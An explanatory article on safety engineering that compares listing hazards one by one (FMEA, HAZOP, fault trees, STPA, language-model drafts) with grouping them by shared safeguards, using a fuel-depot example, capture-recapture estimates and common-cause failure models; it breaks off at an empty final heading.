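# Grouping Risks by Shared Mitigation or Listing Them One by One: How Each Handles Unanticipated Failures

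## What is the difference between listing risks and grouping them by mitigation?

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems, such as chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors, from harming people, property or the environment. They can organise the failures they anticipate in two ways. In risk-by-risk enumeration, they list specific things that could go wrong and decide on a response to each. In grouping by mitigation, they sort possible failures by the safeguard that would deal with them, whatever the cause. Established methods of hazard analysis mostly produce lists. The weakness of a list is that somebody has to think of a risk before anyone can respond to it, which gets harder as a system grows more complex and changes more often.

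### Hazards, risks and the hazard log

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. Risk is a rating of a hazard that combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. "Listing risks" usually means listing hazards and rating the risk of each. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for military equipment, has a table for rating risk with four categories of severity and six levels of probability. An accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. The risk of such an accident is "serious" if it is "remote", meaning unlikely but possible during the life of the equipment, and "medium" if it is "improbable".

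A mitigation, or safeguard, is anything that prevents a hazard from causing harm or reduces the harm. The department ranks mitigations by how effective it expects them to be. Removing the hazard through a different design or material ranks highest, followed by design changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, devices that interrupt an accident in progress, warning systems, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

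Engineers keep the results in a hazard log, the record of identified hazards, their severity and the response to each. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), expects a project team to start the log as early as possible and to update it for as long as the system exists. It also tells teams not to delete hazards they no longer believe in, but to mark them "not considered credible" and record the reasons. The US Department of Defense has been warier of closing entries. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the US standard, explains that the department dropped an older notion of "residual" risk partly because that notion encouraged teams to close a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it further.

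An unanticipated failure is one that was not on any list when engineers analysed the system. A hazard that the team considered and dismissed does not qualify, even if it comes as a shock when it happens, and neither does a listed hazard whose safeguard broke. Miller and Lakhani (2025) make a similar distinction in *PHAs* (process hazard analyses), in their advice on learning from past accidents. They separate cases where the original analysis missed the hazard, which are unanticipated failures in this sense, from cases where a safeguard failed or had never really been a safeguard.

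### Three methods of listing

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail (its failure modes) and work out how each would affect the whole system. The method goes back to a US military procedure of 1949. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, applies it to two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Ninety per cent of failures are open circuits, which do no harm because the other amplifier carries on. Five per cent are short circuits, which disable both amplifiers. The remaining five per cent cover 28 rarer modes, and the handbook assumes, to be safe, that all of them are fatal rather than tracing their effects. On these figures, the chance that an amplifier will fail and disable the system is 2 in 10,000. Treating every amplifier failure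 as fatal would make the estimate ten times as high.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines the process that the equipment is meant to carry out. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), it came from the British company ICI, where in the early 1960s three people met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a phenol plant. A HAZOP team divides a plant into small sections, such as a tank or a length of pipe, and pairs guide words with the quantities that matter in each section. "More" with "flow" means a higher flow than the designers intended, "less" means a lower one, and "reverse" means flow in the wrong direction. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards are already in place. A table from the power company Hydro Tasmania (2026) lists possible causes of "more flow", including a control valve that fails open,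 a broken controller, a rupture downstream and a bypass valve opened by accident.

The guide words make it hard to skip a deviation, but the team still has to supply the causes. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten operating companies, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out that a team can raise the right deviation and fail to recognise what might cause it.

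Fault tree analysis runs backwards from the accident. Boeing credits the idea to Bell Telephone Laboratories, in 1962. The analyst picks an accident, called the top event, asks what could directly cause it, then asks what could cause those causes, and continues down to basic faults that need no further breakdown. In the diagram an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, gives the example of a water tank with two pumps, either of which can keep it supplied. The supply fails only if both pumps fail, and each pump has four possible faults. In symbols, with A and B for the faults of the two pumps:

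top event = (A1 or A2 or A3 or A4) and (B1 or B2 or B3 or B4)

Multiplying this out gives sixteen pairs of faults. Each pair is enough to cause the accident, though neither fault is enough alone. Engineers call these pairs minimal cut sets. If every fault has a probability of 1 in 100 and the faults are independent, each pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the probability that the supply fails is roughly 16 in 10,000.

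Large projects often use several methods together. Teikari describes how engineers working on a Korean digital reactor shutdown system took their main hazards from an FMEA, ran a HAZOP on the software, and then built fault trees for the weak spots found in the HAZOP.

However they combine the methods, the engineers finish with a finite set of entries. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a fault tree covers only the faults that its analysts judge realistic. Vesely and colleagues go further and call it "simply impossible" to identify every hazard, or every combination of component failures, in a system of any complexity. They also show with a small calculation why the omissions matter. Suppose an analyst includes events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and leaves out rarer ones, at about 1 in 10,000. The designers then duplicate the equipment,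 so that two of the included events have to coincide, and the calculated probability of failure falls to 1 in 1,000,000. The omitted events still have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated, and it will probably fail, in the handbook's phrase, "in a way not considered".

### Starting from the safeguard

When engineers group risks by mitigation, they start with an existing or proposed safeguard instead of a hazard, and ask which hazards it would address. A safeguard they rely on for many hazards is a shared mitigation. Its coverage is the proportion of hazards, listed or not, that it would stop if it worked.

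Google DeepMind has recently grouped the risks of advanced AI explicitly by mitigation, and engineers in older industries reason this way too, often without naming it. Miller and Lakhani, who are process-safety consultants, recommend something close to it for severe accidents. They have seen teams drop a scenario because nobody could name a likely cause, or because it needed two independent failures at once. They advise assuming that the bad outcome happens and asking what would detect it or limit the damage. For example, if a compressor vibrates violently enough to leak, a team that insists on a cause may never discuss the case. Starting from the leak would soon lead the team to vibration sensors and gas detectors, which would be useful whatever caused the vibration. Miller and Lakhani mean this to improve a hazard analysis, though, and they still want the scenario written down.

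### A fuel storage tank

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A depot stores diesel in large steel tanks, and its engineers have listed four ways in which a tank could overflow:

- The inlet valve sticks open.
- The gauge gives a false low reading, and the operator keeps pumping into a full tank.
- A clerk orders more fuel than the tank has room for.
- A driver connects the hose to the wrong tank, one that is already nearly full.

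When the depot works through its list one risk at a time, it gives each risk its own remedy. It tests the valves regularly, calibrates the gauges, requires a second signature on orders and buys hose couplings that fit only the right tank. These remedies are sensible, but each does little about the other risks on the list. Calibrating a gauge, for example, will not close a stuck valve.

Engineers who sort by mitigation would notice that all four cases end with diesel rising past a certain height. They would fit every tank with an independent high-level cut-off. This is a float switch near the top, with its own wiring and its own shut-off valve, which closes when the fuel lifts the float. The cut-off must be independent because it would fail when needed if it relied on the false gauge or the stuck valve.

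A HAZOP team would group the causes in nearly the same way, since it would list all four under the single deviation "more level". This groups them by their effect on the process. It becomes a grouping by mitigation once someone finds a safeguard that works for all of them.

Other ways of sorting produce different groups. Sorting by cause puts the valve and the gauge under equipment failure and the order and the hose under human error, although one device stops all four. Sorting by type of harm puts an overflow with every other spill that could pollute the ground or catch fire, including leaks that no cut-off could prevent. Sorting by subject area assigns the valve to the mechanical engineers, the gauge to the instrument technicians and the order to the purchasing office. These groupings are useful, for example when a purchasing office needs to know which hazards are its own, but someone who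 knows only that a hazard is a "human error" does not know what would stop it.

Now suppose that three things go wrong that are not on the depot's list.

An update to the delivery software swaps litres for US gallons, and an order for 20,000 litres arrives as 20,000 gallons, nearly four times as much. The float cut-off stops the delivery because it responds to the height of the fuel, whatever the cause. A different team might have had this failure on its list, because the HAZOP checklist for the Korean reactor software included a question about inputs in the wrong physical units. Whether a failure is unanticipated depends on the list, and a better list would miss fewer failures.

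Later, one of the tanks corrodes near its base and begins to leak. The fuel is at a normal level, so the cut-off never operates. The only safeguard that helps is the containment wall, a low wall around the tank that holds spilled fuel. It doesn't prevent the leak, but it keeps the diesel out of the soil and the nearest river. It would also hold the fuel from an overflow if the cut-off failed.

Then a supplier delivers the wrong chemical, which gives off a toxic vapour once in the tank. Neither safeguard helps, because the level is normal, the steel is sound and the vapour drifts over the containment wall towards the people downwind.

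An invented example can be made to favour either approach. Adding three more mix-ups over units to this one would make the cut-off look superb, while adding three more vapours would make it look like a waste of money. The better choice depends on what proportion of unforeseen failures in real systems pass through a point, like the rising fuel, where a shared safeguard can catch them, and on how many the engineers would have caught if they had spent the same effort on a longer and better list.

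The depot can use both approaches. Its engineers could hardly have thought of the cut-off without first listing some ways to overfill a tank and seeing what they had in common, and they can keep testing valves after fitting it. The UK Ministry of Defence wants reports from a hazard log to show which controls relate to which hazards, and it gives each control an owner because a hazard usually has several controls managed by different people. A team can therefore read the same log by hazard or by control. If the depot's log were grouped by control, it would list four entries under the cut-off, and the cut-off's owner would see how much depends on one float switch.

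## How many hazards do lists miss?

Researchers have to estimate how many hazards a list misses, because anyone who could name the missing ones would add them. Some researchers take past accidents and ask whether a hazard analysis would have identified the causes. Others have two teams analyse the same system, then compare their lists. Both kinds of study are rare. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, noted that critics often called hazard analyses incomplete but had little basis for saying so, because hardly anyone had tested the methods scientifically.

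### Checking lists against real accidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. For each of four methods, they judged which contributors to each incident a team would have identified if it had analysed the whole plant beforehand. The methods were HAZOP; FMEA; action error analysis, which examines what happens when an operator gets a step wrong; and the management oversight and risk tree, a standard chart of the ways an organisation can fail to prevent an accident.

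Overall, the methods would have identified 55 per cent of the contributors. The figure was 66 per cent for physical causes, 49 per cent for human ones and 33 per cent for causes in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to find. Management problems also tended to appear only in general terms. For example, an analysis might have recorded that poor training could cause accidents without identifying the particular gap that caused one.

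These figures depend on hindsight. Suokas and Pyy had to imagine what a team would have found, and a cause that looks obvious after an accident may not have been obvious before it, so a real team might have found fewer causes than they estimated. But incidents are also a skewed sample of hazards. They happen where safeguards are missing or weak, and hazards that everyone recognises usually have good safeguards. A method that would miss 45 per cent of the contributors to accidents may therefore miss a smaller share of all hazards.

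Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), had several analysts examine the same object independently and compared their results with each other, with the results of other methods and with accident records. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports that Suokas's analysts using HAZOP found 89 per cent of the known hazards of the kinds that HAZOP looks for, and 71 per cent of those in accident reports. The analysts agreed completely on the hazards in only one of three experiments, and agreement fell as low as 50 per cent when Suokas also counted the events leading up to an accident and permanent pitfalls in the workplace. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

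Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the way analysts search. Their procedures prompt them to think of possibilities, as the guide words in a HAZOP do, but don't cover every possibility as an algorithm would.

Some omissions happen simply because nobody looked. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports that more than 80 per cent of the thousands it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. It estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during such non-routine work. The firm has also had pairs of equally expert teams analyse the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80 per cent, and each team missed only 5 per cent of the major scenarios that the other found. The firm sells HAZOPs, so it has an interest in these numbers. But if they are even roughly right, many plants could avoid some unanticipated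 accidents by analysing start-up as carefully as normal running, without any new method.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Two lists can also give an estimate of how many hazards are on neither. Caseley and colleagues used a technique called capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose a biologist catches 20 animals, tags them and lets them go, then later catches 30, of which 15 have tags. Half of the second catch has tags, so the 20 tagged animals are probably about half the population, which makes the population about 40. For hazards, one team's list takes the place of the tagged animals and the other team's list is the second catch:

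estimated total = N1 × N2 / N12

Here N1 and N2 are the numbers of hazards on the two lists, and N12 is the number that appear on both.

The chance to try this came when two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, their analysts had similar experience, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on early safety work. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard logs halfway through the assessment. A different auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, did the same at the end.

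| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | On at least one list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-point, all hazards | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Mid-point, without abandoned enhancements | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

At the mid-point, the formula gave an estimated total of about 84 hazards, implying that some 20 were on neither list and that each contractor had found only about half. By the end, the estimate was about 47, one more than the contractors had found between them, and each had found between 85 and 88 per cent of that total. Caseley and colleagues suggest that finding about 85 per cent of hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result.

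The early mismatch was less alarming than it looked. Some hazards belonged to optional enhancements that the project later abandoned, and leaving those out lowers the estimate to about 67. The contractors had also not finished their analyses, and their hazards differed partly because their designs did. Some gaps were probably real, however. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. At the end of the assessment, the ministry told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions.

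The auditors also had to decide what counted as the same hazard. One contractor had listed "human error", while the other had listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals as three separate entries. A stricter auditor would have accepted fewer matches and estimated a larger total. With 30 final matches instead of 35, the estimate would have been about 55.

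A more serious problem is that some hazards are harder to find than others. The formula works only if the two searches are independent and every hazard is about equally easy to find. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that "easy" hazards can bias the result, and the bias can be large. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two teams finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each list then has 50 entries, and on average the lists share 41, nearly all of them easy. The formula estimates the total as 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the teams have found 59 hazards, so they would conclude that they had missed about two instead of the actual 41.

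Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they probably missed some of the same hazards. A hazard that neither could have imagined would not have affected any of the three numbers in the formula, so 47 is better read as a minimum. Capture-recapture is a good way to show that a list is poor, as it did at the mid-point, but close agreement between two lists is much weaker evidence that they are complete.

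### Looking for unsafe commands instead of broken parts

HAZOP and FMEA are older than most of the software that now controls machinery, and newer methods might miss fewer hazards. The best-known is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004. *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can happen when components interact unsafely, even if none of them has failed. Analysts therefore look for unsafe commands, which they call unsafe control actions, as well as broken parts.

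Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. An STPA of such a system would go roughly as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths and injuries, and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the car gets too close to an object ahead.
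2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system give commands to which others and what information comes back. The collision controller receives data from the radar, the camera and other sensors, and sends commands to the warning indicator and the brakes.
3. They take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it when it is necessary, give it when it is dangerous, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Braking is dangerous, for instance, if the road is clear and another car is close behind.
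4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about. The brakes and the radar might both be in perfect order while the software mistakes a stationary lorry for a bridge. The analysts then write a requirement that would prevent it.

Suokas and Pyy found that the older methods did worst on maintenance and management, the kinds of cause that STPA is meant to include. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), which argues for STPA in the process industry, points out that few of the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion were random device failures. When components did fail, it was mostly because of inadequate maintenance procedures.

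In the handbook, Leveson claims that the method can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously discovered only once a system was in use. The experimental evidence is more modest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each group applied fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA, each to a different system, and wrote down the safety requirements it found.

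STPA accounted for 44 per cent of the requirements, FMEA for 33 per cent and fault trees for 23 per cent. The students using STPA also found 70 per cent of the different types of requirement, against 60 per cent for FMEA and 30 per cent for fault trees. But they took longer, averaging 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. Compared with FMEA, STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements in about 23 per cent more time, so the extra time could explain part of its lead. The percentages also cover only what the students wrote down, so they don't measure how many hazards all three groups missed.

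Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system and got similar results from both. That may be because they used a version of FMEA adapted to software, in which a failure mode can be an unwanted action, such as braking for no reason, that an STPA team would call an unsafe control action. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a comparison in which Leveson's own group used STPA on an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. Teikari reviewed experience with STPA up to 2014 and found it very positive, but wanted more of it to come from independent users.

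STPA probably finds hazards that older methods miss, especially in systems controlled by software. But it still produces a list, which can only be as complete as the diagram the analysts draw in the second step. If they forget that a maintenance contractor can switch the radar off, the diagram will omit that command and they won't examine it.

### Hazard lists written by language models

Analysts can lengthen a list with less effort by having a large language model draft it, but early attempts went badly. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) reports that ChatGPT could not state a single hazard for a satellite in the form STPA requires, and kept listing component failures, such as a processing unit failing to execute commands. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini whole analyses to do alone and found that neither reasoned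 about the system as a whole.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o, produce complete HAZOP worksheets from the same plant diagram. The worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, which the US Department of Defense ranks among the least effective kinds.

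Newer models have done better in some respects. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of the 3,000 cases they had taken from certified engineers' hazard analyses for the car industry. In every case, the car's motor drove the wheels when it should not have, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic varied. Given three examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.2 for matching the chain of events that the experts had described, often because the models left out important details of the situation.

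The models were also poor at rating risk. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common risk classes equally. Asking the models to reason step by step made one dangerous error more common. They said that no special safety requirements were necessary, when the experts had said they were, in 41 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may soon be out of date. But a better score would not show whether a model can find a hazard that nobody has thought of, because every case in the test started with a named malfunction.

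Giving the model a narrower job seems to help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool in which ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The language model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one without explanation. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also writes the control structure from which the software creates the entries, and it does so without similar constraints. If it leaves out a controller, the software creates no entries for that controller.

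Results also depend on the quality of the model. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse itself, a strong pair of models produced all eight rules the researchers had worked out for governing such tools, while a weaker pair produced three. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes another structured process, in which engineers review the model's work at set points. In a small manufacturing trial, this process gave better results than plain prompting and took experts less time than the usual workshops, but its list was less complete than one experts made alone.

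An AI's list can also affect what the engineers find. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who read an AI's analysis first will tend to think in its categories, check its entries instead of looking for gaps, and doubt themselves when they notice something it left out. Managers who see a draft within minutes may also allow less time for the work. The argument is theoretical and draws on research into automation in other fields, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is in hazard analysis.

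Engineers who read a model's list of hazards before writing their own could lose the benefit of having it. Suppose engineers working alone would find 70 per cent of the hazards and a model would find 50 per cent, independently of each other. If the engineers work separately from the model and the lists are then merged, the merged list misses 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, and contains 85 per cent. If reading the model's list first lowers the share the engineers find themselves to 40 per cent, the merged list misses 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, and contains 70 per cent, no more than the engineers would have found without the model.

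Siddique recommends that the engineers and the AI work separately and then combine their results, or that the engineers finish their own analysis before asking the AI for gaps. Working separately also gives the team two lists to compare by capture-recapture. A team that starts by editing the model's list can't do this, because the overlap between the original and edited lists is no guide to what both missed.

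### What lists are good for

An incomplete list is still useful, and some of its uses would be hard to replace. Specific entries make it easier to decide who should act. The contractor who wrote "inadequate training" could assign that hazard to whoever ran the training, but the one who wrote "human error" had no obvious person to give it to. The UK Ministry of Defence gives each control an owner, which works best when entries are specific.

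Other people can also check a list. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared the safeguards recorded in 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia with those on the plants' diagrams. Completeness varied a good deal with the experience of the person leading the study, and tended to improve when teams revisited a HAZOP later. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that automates some of the checking and found links between entries that were missing from the STPA handbook's own examples. An auditor can also look for missing categories, such as start-up and shutdown. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, asked that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

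Lists help engineers decide what to deal with first. In the version of FMEA that Sulaman and colleagues used, analysts score each failure mode from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply the scores to get a priority number between 1 and 125. Such numbers are less exact than they look. The two contractors in the defence study gave the same severity to only 23 of their 35 shared hazards, and for two hazards, one contractor chose negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials, but nobody would have noticed them without both logs to compare.

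A list can also reveal a hazard that has no safeguard. In the invented fuel depot, neither the float cut-off nor the containment wall could protect against a toxic vapour. If somebody had listed a delivery of the wrong chemical, the space for existing safeguards would have been empty, and the depot could have started testing deliveries before unloading them. Engineers who start from their existing safeguards and ask what each would stop have no particular reason to think of a hazard that none of them would stop.

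Finally, lists can grow with experience. Suokas and Pyy recommended that plants systematically collect operating experience to supplement their design-stage analyses, and HAZOP teams can add what they learn when they revisit a study. This takes a lot of work. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, describe HAZOP and FMEA as successful and recognized worldwide, but also as repetitive, laborious and dependent on the quality of people's imagination. A team could learn about some of the hazards it failed to imagine from other companies' accidents, but Siddique notes that companies usually keep their incident records private for fear of liability and to protect their intellectual property.

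## Why can a shared mitigation stop a failure nobody listed, and when does it not?

A safeguard can stop a failure nobody listed if it responds to the failure's effect, whatever the cause, as the float cut-off did at the invented fuel depot. The case for shared mitigations depends on how many unlisted failures lead to a state some safeguard can handle, and on whether that safeguard still works at that point.

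### Many causes, few states

People can overfill a fuel tank in many ways, but the fuel always has to rise to the top before it spills out. A safeguard that responds to the rising fuel works the same way whatever the cause, so engineers can install it without knowing all the causes.

A fault tree makes the point more exactly. Let C1 to Cn stand for the causes of overfilling that the analyst has listed, and S for a failure of the cut-off:

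overflow = (C1 or C2 or ... or Cn) and S

If the analyst has forgotten a cause, it belongs inside the brackets with the others, and an overflow still requires S. Testing the inlet valves, by contrast, makes one of the causes in the brackets less likely but leaves the others, including the forgotten one, as likely as before.

In the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s small calculation, the omitted events had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Suppose the designers, without knowing what those events are, add a safeguard that works against all of them but fails one time in 100. The chance of an accident from the omitted events falls to about 1 in 1,000,000, which is roughly the risk the designers originally thought they had.

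The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reasoned similarly after the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) begins with the need to keep liquid inside the vessels meant to hold it, and the first sixteen recommendations are about strengthening the systems that do so. An engineer can accept that aim without a complete list of the ways liquid might get out.

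Engineers also have to decide where in the sequence of events a safeguard should act. A later safeguard usually covers more causes, because more of them have led to the same event by then, but it can prevent less of the harm. A containment wall covers leaks as well as overflows, but the fuel has already escaped the tank when it reaches the wall, and petrol vapour can drift over the top.

The response also has to be acceptable for every cause that might trigger it. Operators can respond to almost any sign of trouble in a nuclear reactor with a scram, or rapid shutdown. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), explain why designers should not make every small deviation trigger one. A scram releases no radioactivity, but it rapidly changes the reactor's temperature and pressure, and frequent scrams can damage the reactor.

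### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a much broader argument for preparing for dangers that nobody can predict. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), contrasts two strategies. Under a strategy of anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. His example is a drug industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

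Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better than anticipation because so much of life is uncertain. He thought anticipation was better only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on what they know. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of his book, reduces this to two requirements, that change is predictable and that people know what to do about it. If only one of these holds, Wildavsky still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because precautions may do more harm than good and may use up resources that would have saved more lives elsewhere.

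By this test, a valve with a known fault and a known remedy is a good candidate for anticipation, and the depot is right to list it. An unlisted failure doesn't qualify, since nobody predicted it. A shared mitigation falls between anticipation and resilience. It resembles resilience because nobody has to predict the cause, but engineers do have to predict the dangerous state and install the safeguard in advance.

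Wildavsky also had something more flexible in mind than a float switch. He wanted many people to try things, make small mistakes and adjust, and he argued that they should sample the unknown "in small doses" to keep their ability to cope in good order. That is sensible advice for a hazard that can cause small accidents before a large one, so a depot can learn this way from minor spills but not from explosions.

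Short found the book's examples strong but doubted its general conclusion. Wildavsky reasoned that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the new things must bring more safety than danger. Short replied that science had discovered many of these hazards through research and careful monitoring, rather than introduced them, and that the discoveries improved both anticipation and resilience. He partly credited public health monitoring for lower death rates, and argued that some of that monitoring might not have existed under Wildavsky's preferred policies. He also objected that a benefit to society is little comfort to people harmed by others' errors.

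*Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* points out that neither strategy helps if people know nothing about a threat, but that they often know something about threats that seem unknown. During the Black Death, Venetians knew that something was spreading the disease, though not that it was a bacterium. Knowledge of that kind is often enough for a shared mitigation. Keeping the sick away from the healthy can slow a disease whatever causes it, provided that it spreads from the sick to the healthy. If rats and fleas bring it into the house instead, isolating the sick does not block that route.

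### How much coverage matters

Suppose a team lists 86 per cent of a system's hazards, about the share that each of the two defence contractors had found by the end of their assessment. Suppose also that the specific remedy for each listed hazard works 99 per cent of the time. These remedies would then stop 0.86 × 0.99, or about 85 per cent, of all hazards. Almost all of the remaining 15 per cent would be hazards that nobody listed.

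A shared safeguard covers 80 per cent of all hazards, listed or not, and works 95 per cent of the time. Alone, it stops 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, of hazards and misses 24 per cent, while the list alone misses 15 per cent. If the team uses both, and the two are independent, the safeguard misses 24 per cent of the hazards that get past the list, so 0.15 × 0.24, or about 3.6 per cent, of all hazards get past both.

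This result assumes that the safeguard covers unlisted hazards as well as it covers listed ones. Suppose it still covers 80 per cent of the listed hazards but only 40 per cent of the unlisted ones. It then stops 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 per cent, of the 14 per cent that nobody listed, and the other 62 per cent get through:

hazards left = 0.14 × 0.62 + 0.86 × 0.01 × 0.24 = about 8.9 per cent

The second term, for listed hazards whose remedy and shared safeguard both fail, is only 0.2 per cent, so the outcome depends almost entirely on coverage of the unlisted hazards.

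| Share of unlisted hazards that the safeguard covers | Share of all hazards left by the list and safeguard together |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 6.2% |
| 40% | 8.9% |
| 0% | 14.2% |

Raising the safeguard's reliability from 95 per cent to 99 would reduce the total only from 8.9 per cent to 8.6. Making the list longer would help much more. Halving the share of hazards the team missed, from 14 per cent to 7, would reduce the total to about 4.6 per cent, even with the poorer coverage. A team that doubts its safeguard's coverage may therefore gain more from another month of work on the list than from a more reliable switch.

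A team cannot directly measure what proportion of unlisted hazards a safeguard would stop, because that would require a list of them. It could estimate the proportion from failures that came to light after it designed the safeguard, or from extra hazards that a second team found. But hazards that nobody has noticed may be different from these.

Coverage is probably lower for unlisted hazards than for listed ones, because engineers choose safeguards with the listed hazards in mind. They may also have missed a hazard because it causes harm in a way they had not considered, like the toxic vapour at the depot. But if a team simply forgot to analyse start-up, many of the failures it missed will probably lead to the same high levels and high pressures as the failures it listed, and the existing safeguards may well stop them. Coverage probably varies a lot between systems, so 40 and 80 per cent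 are only illustrations.

The calculation also counts every hazard equally. A safeguard that stops nineteen small spills and misses one explosion has 95 per cent coverage, even though the explosion could do more harm than all the spills combined.

### Safeguards that fail together

The main objection to relying on shared mitigations is that they may not fail independently. The 3.6 per cent came from multiplying two figures, which is valid only if one safeguard's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several safeguards, or disables a safeguard together with the thing it protects. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such events can cancel the benefit of having more than one safeguard. They date the first guidance on modelling these failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

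A common-cause failure needs a cause and something that exposes several components to it, which engineers call a coupling factor. For example, two pumps might share a design, a damp room or a technician. If the technician misunderstands the manual, both pumps may get the same wrong setting.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, in which beta (β) is the share of a safeguard's failures that also disable the others. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q:

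probability that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time. If the safeguards are independent, β is zero and they fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.1 per cent and the second is about 0.008 per cent, so they fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time. That is about eleven times as often as if they were independent.

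With β at 0.1, adding a third safeguard of the same kind would lower the chance of total failure only from 0.108 per cent to 0.100 per cent, whereas it would make the system a hundred times safer if failures were independent. Keeping two safeguards and halving β would lower the chance to about 0.06 per cent. Looking for what two safeguards have in common is therefore usually more useful than adding a third.

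The model is crude because it assumes that every shared failure disables all the safeguards at once, although a shared cause may disable only two out of four. More detailed models can represent these partial failures, but they need more data, which are scarce because common-cause failures of good equipment are rare. Engineers therefore often estimate β from a checklist about the equipment's design, installation and operation, so the estimate depends partly on their judgement.

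### Twenty-seven programs

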